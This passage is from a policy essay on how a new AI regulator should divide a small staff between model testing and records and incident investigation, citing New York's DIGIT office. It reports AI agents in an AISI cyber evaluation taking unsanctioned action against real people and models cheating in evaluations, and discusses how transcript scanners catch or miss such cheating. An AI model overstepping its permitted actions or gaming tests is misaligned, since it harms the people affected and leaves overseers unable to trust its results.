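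A secure place to run the tests is much harder to borrow. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work still to do. Since this happened at AISI, a new regulator should be very reluctant to run dangerous tests in a laboratory it has just built.

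Forecasting comes last in the table because it is cheap and quick to add, even though a good forecast can change the other priorities. For instance, AISI found that recent freely downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A regulator that finds a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model may therefore have less than half a year to warn hospitals and power companies before anyone can download a model with similar ability.

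Forecasts can also be wrong: recent models progressed to longer cyber tasks faster than the trend AISI had measured. Forecasts should therefore guide hiring and budgets, where a regulator can correct them every year, rather than set fixed limits in law.

### Lawyers, buyers and investigators

Regulatory sandboxes, where officials work directly with companies trying out AI systems, are a useful test of the mix of skills a regulator needs. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, argues that the authorities running them must combine technical knowledge with expertise in regulation and fundamental rights. Companies may stop trusting a sandbox if its staff don't understand the technology. Officials without legal expertise could approve a system that breaks equality or data protection law.

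The sandboxes Ahern describes are mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applicants, where discrimination is an obvious danger. A regulator of frontier models needs fewer rights specialists, but it needs them early, while it is still choosing which risks to examine. Ahern notes that little research exists on whether sandboxes work, so the case for this mix of expertise rests more on the range of legal duties than on measured results.

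Rule drafters need technical knowledge because definitions can become outdated within months. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model in January 2025 after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. This is one reason they would let an agency set the definition. They also think legislators probably added the $100 million limit to reassure small companies, so it wasn't simply a drafting error.

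Contract managers are easy to overlook. Langevin argues that agencies need both AI specialists and "AI-enabling" staff, such as procurement experts, privacy lawyers and programme managers. Langevin writes about agencies that use AI, but a regulator that buys tests also needs both.

The capacity to investigate incidents is worth building before anything has gone wrong. Logs get deleted and witnesses change jobs, so an investigator who arrives a year after the first serious incident may find little to examine. AISI could publish an investigation of its own incident in October 2026 because it had run the test itself. For an incident inside a company, investigators would need a legal right to the records and a rule that the company must keep them. A new regulator can borrow experienced people from aviation or cybersecurity agencies and teach them about AI.

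### Twenty posts and two years

Suppose a new regulator has 20 posts and two years before its rules apply. It will oversee eight developers, each releasing three major models a year. It could divide the posts in either of these ways:

| Posts | Testing plan | Records plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chief scientist | 1 | 1 |
| Model testers | 9 | 4 |
| Engineers for secure testing | 3 | 1 |
| Rule drafters and enforcement lawyers | 3 | 4 |
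| Incident investigators | 1 | 4 |
| Contract managers | 1 | 3 |
| Specialists in rights and social harms | 1 | 2 |
| Forecaster | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **20** |

We assume that each person works 48 weeks a year, that a thorough evaluation takes 18 weeks of testers' time, and that an incident takes 16 weeks of investigators' time. Each contract manager can oversee four outside evaluations a year.

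Under the testing plan, the regulator could start evaluating three models on the first day of enforcement, with three testers on each. It could evaluate all 24 over the year (9 × 48 / 18). But it could investigate only three incidents a year, one at a time, and its three lawyers would struggle to handle a large court case while updating the rules.

Under the records plan, the regulator could investigate two incidents at once from the first day, with two people on each, and handle 12 a year. It would have more people to read companies' reports and take companies to court. Its own testers could evaluate only about ten models a year. It could buy 12 more evaluations, but if no good evaluator were available, it would have to rely on developers' own tests for more than half of the models.

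The choice between the plans depends first on assumptions about recruitment. If half of the scientific, testing and engineering posts are still empty when enforcement starts, the testing plan will be short six or seven people and unable to serve most of its purpose, while the records plan will be short three people.

The records plan relies on eight more outside evaluations a year than the testing plan could oversee. At €500,000 each, those eight would cost €4 million, while the five extra testers in the testing plan might cost €750,000. Hiring the testers would therefore be much cheaper, if it succeeds.

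The choice also depends on the regulator's legal powers. Without a right to company records, the four investigators would spend much of their time asking for documents. A regulator that has this right but must follow ordinary pay scales should start with the records plan. One that can pay specialists well but needs companies' consent to see their records has more reason to choose the testing plan, since it can at least test released models without permission.

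Hiring would also take up much of the two years. At the average American times for recruitment and security clearance, and with three months to settle in, a new tester would start doing useful work about 14 months after the job was advertised. To have testers working by the end of the two years, the regulator would have to advertise within the first ten months, and appoint its chief scientist before that if the scientist is to choose the testers.

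New York has had less than a year to set up its AI oversight office, known as DIGIT. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the office on 13 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). She signed the final version of the state's AI safety law in March. The law gives the office power to make rules and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). DIGIT's first full-time hire came on 21 September, 102 days before that date. The hire is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

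From January, large developers must send DIGIT quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. New York's attorney general has set up a separate unit to protect residents from harms caused by AI (Compliance Week, *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down*, 2026), but it was still hiring in mid-November. New York is therefore closer to the records plan, though with far fewer people so far.

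DIGIT can probably borrow staff from the state's financial regulator, which houses it. The regulator's acting head says its virtual currency team tripled in size under the same leadership (Asrow, 2026, *Statement by DFS Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow*), so an office that starts small there need not stay small.

### What AI can do for a small regulator

AI systems already do some of the work in these plans. In October 2025, UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* described a study of 6,390 transcripts, which record what a model did during a test. Many such transcripts run to dozens of pages. At 30 pages each and two minutes a page, one person would need about four working years to read all 6,390. Tests have since grown. One evaluation in *Transect* (2026), by AISI and the company Meridian Labs, produced almost 13 million tokens, or roughly ten million words.

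Somebody has to check these records, because a model that cheats can get a meaningless score. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations in July 2026. Evaluators now use language models to scan transcripts for cheating and faulty tests. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how to build such a scanner, check its results and improve it over repeated rounds.

Scanners find real problems but also make mistakes. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found that scanners exposed flaws in widely used tests that random manual checks would probably have missed. Their accuracy varied with the test, the type of flaw and the model doing the judging, so the study recommends using them to supplement human review. *Transect* warns that evaluators can set up an AI assistant in many ways, which makes results harder to reproduce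 and audit. A company could exploit that difficulty in court.

Suppose a model cheats in 60 of 6,000 transcripts. A scanner catches 90 percent of the cheating and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest transcripts. Staff then have 351 transcripts to read, of which 54 are real cases and 297 are false alarms. At an hour each, this takes about nine weeks. The scanner misses six cases. If staff check the scanner by reading a random 300 of the unflagged transcripts, they will most likely find none of the six. They would learn more by planting transcripts that they know contain cheating and counting how many the scanner catches.

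Automation strengthens the case for the records plan. If AI halves the time testers spend on an evaluation, the plan's four testers could evaluate 21 models a year, nearly as many as nine could before. The regulator would need more computing power and fewer testers. But AI can't give a regulator access to company records or permission to hire, so those would remain the top two rows of the table.

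Companies will automate too. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and Frazier to bring in rules only once AI has made them cheap enough to follow. If reports become cheap to write, a regulator will probably get many more of them, and its own AI will have to do much of the first reading.

However good AI systems become, named officials should choose which risks to examine, hear a company's objections, and decide whether to fine it or order it to withdraw a model, because a minister can dismiss an official who decides badly, and a court or legislature can demand an explanation. Officials also have to watch the AI agents that run tests, as AISI's incident showed, and should avoid relying on a developer's model to judge that developer's products.

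New York's financial regulator has adopted a policy that lets staff use AI in supervision, research and investigations after a review. Asrow adds that using AI helps staff understand its risks and limits.

### Is early investment wasted?

AI will soon make some kinds of knowledge obsolete, which is the obvious objection to building capacity early. Rules of thumb about computing power are becoming outdated, and *Beyond Training* cites several researchers who want to replace or supplement them with measures of what a system can do. Test settings become outdated too. AISI found that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test changed how capable they appeared and how fast the field seemed to be moving. A list of prompts that got past a chatbot's safeguards in 2024 is probably of very little use now.

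Other skills last much longer. A tester who can design a fair comparison can do so for a new kind of model, and a security engineer can still isolate a test. Investigators will still need to preserve evidence, and lawyers will still need to defend decisions in court. American drug trials have kept their phases since 1963, although the drugs have changed enormously.

A regulator should hire permanent staff for skills that stay useful, use short contracts for specialised tests, and rent computing power when it needs it. Winter and Bullock want governments to recruit more talented people than current rules require, as a reserve for emergencies, but good researchers with too little to do may leave. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call in. These experts' ordinary jobs would keep their knowledge up to date at little public cost, but many would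 work for the companies the government was investigating.

Permanent staff also need time to learn new methods. If the nine testers in the testing plan spent one day a week on this, the regulator would lose nearly two posts' worth of testing time and could evaluate about 19 models a year instead of 24. That is a large loss for a small team, but without the training the testers may still be using their first-year methods after the models have changed.
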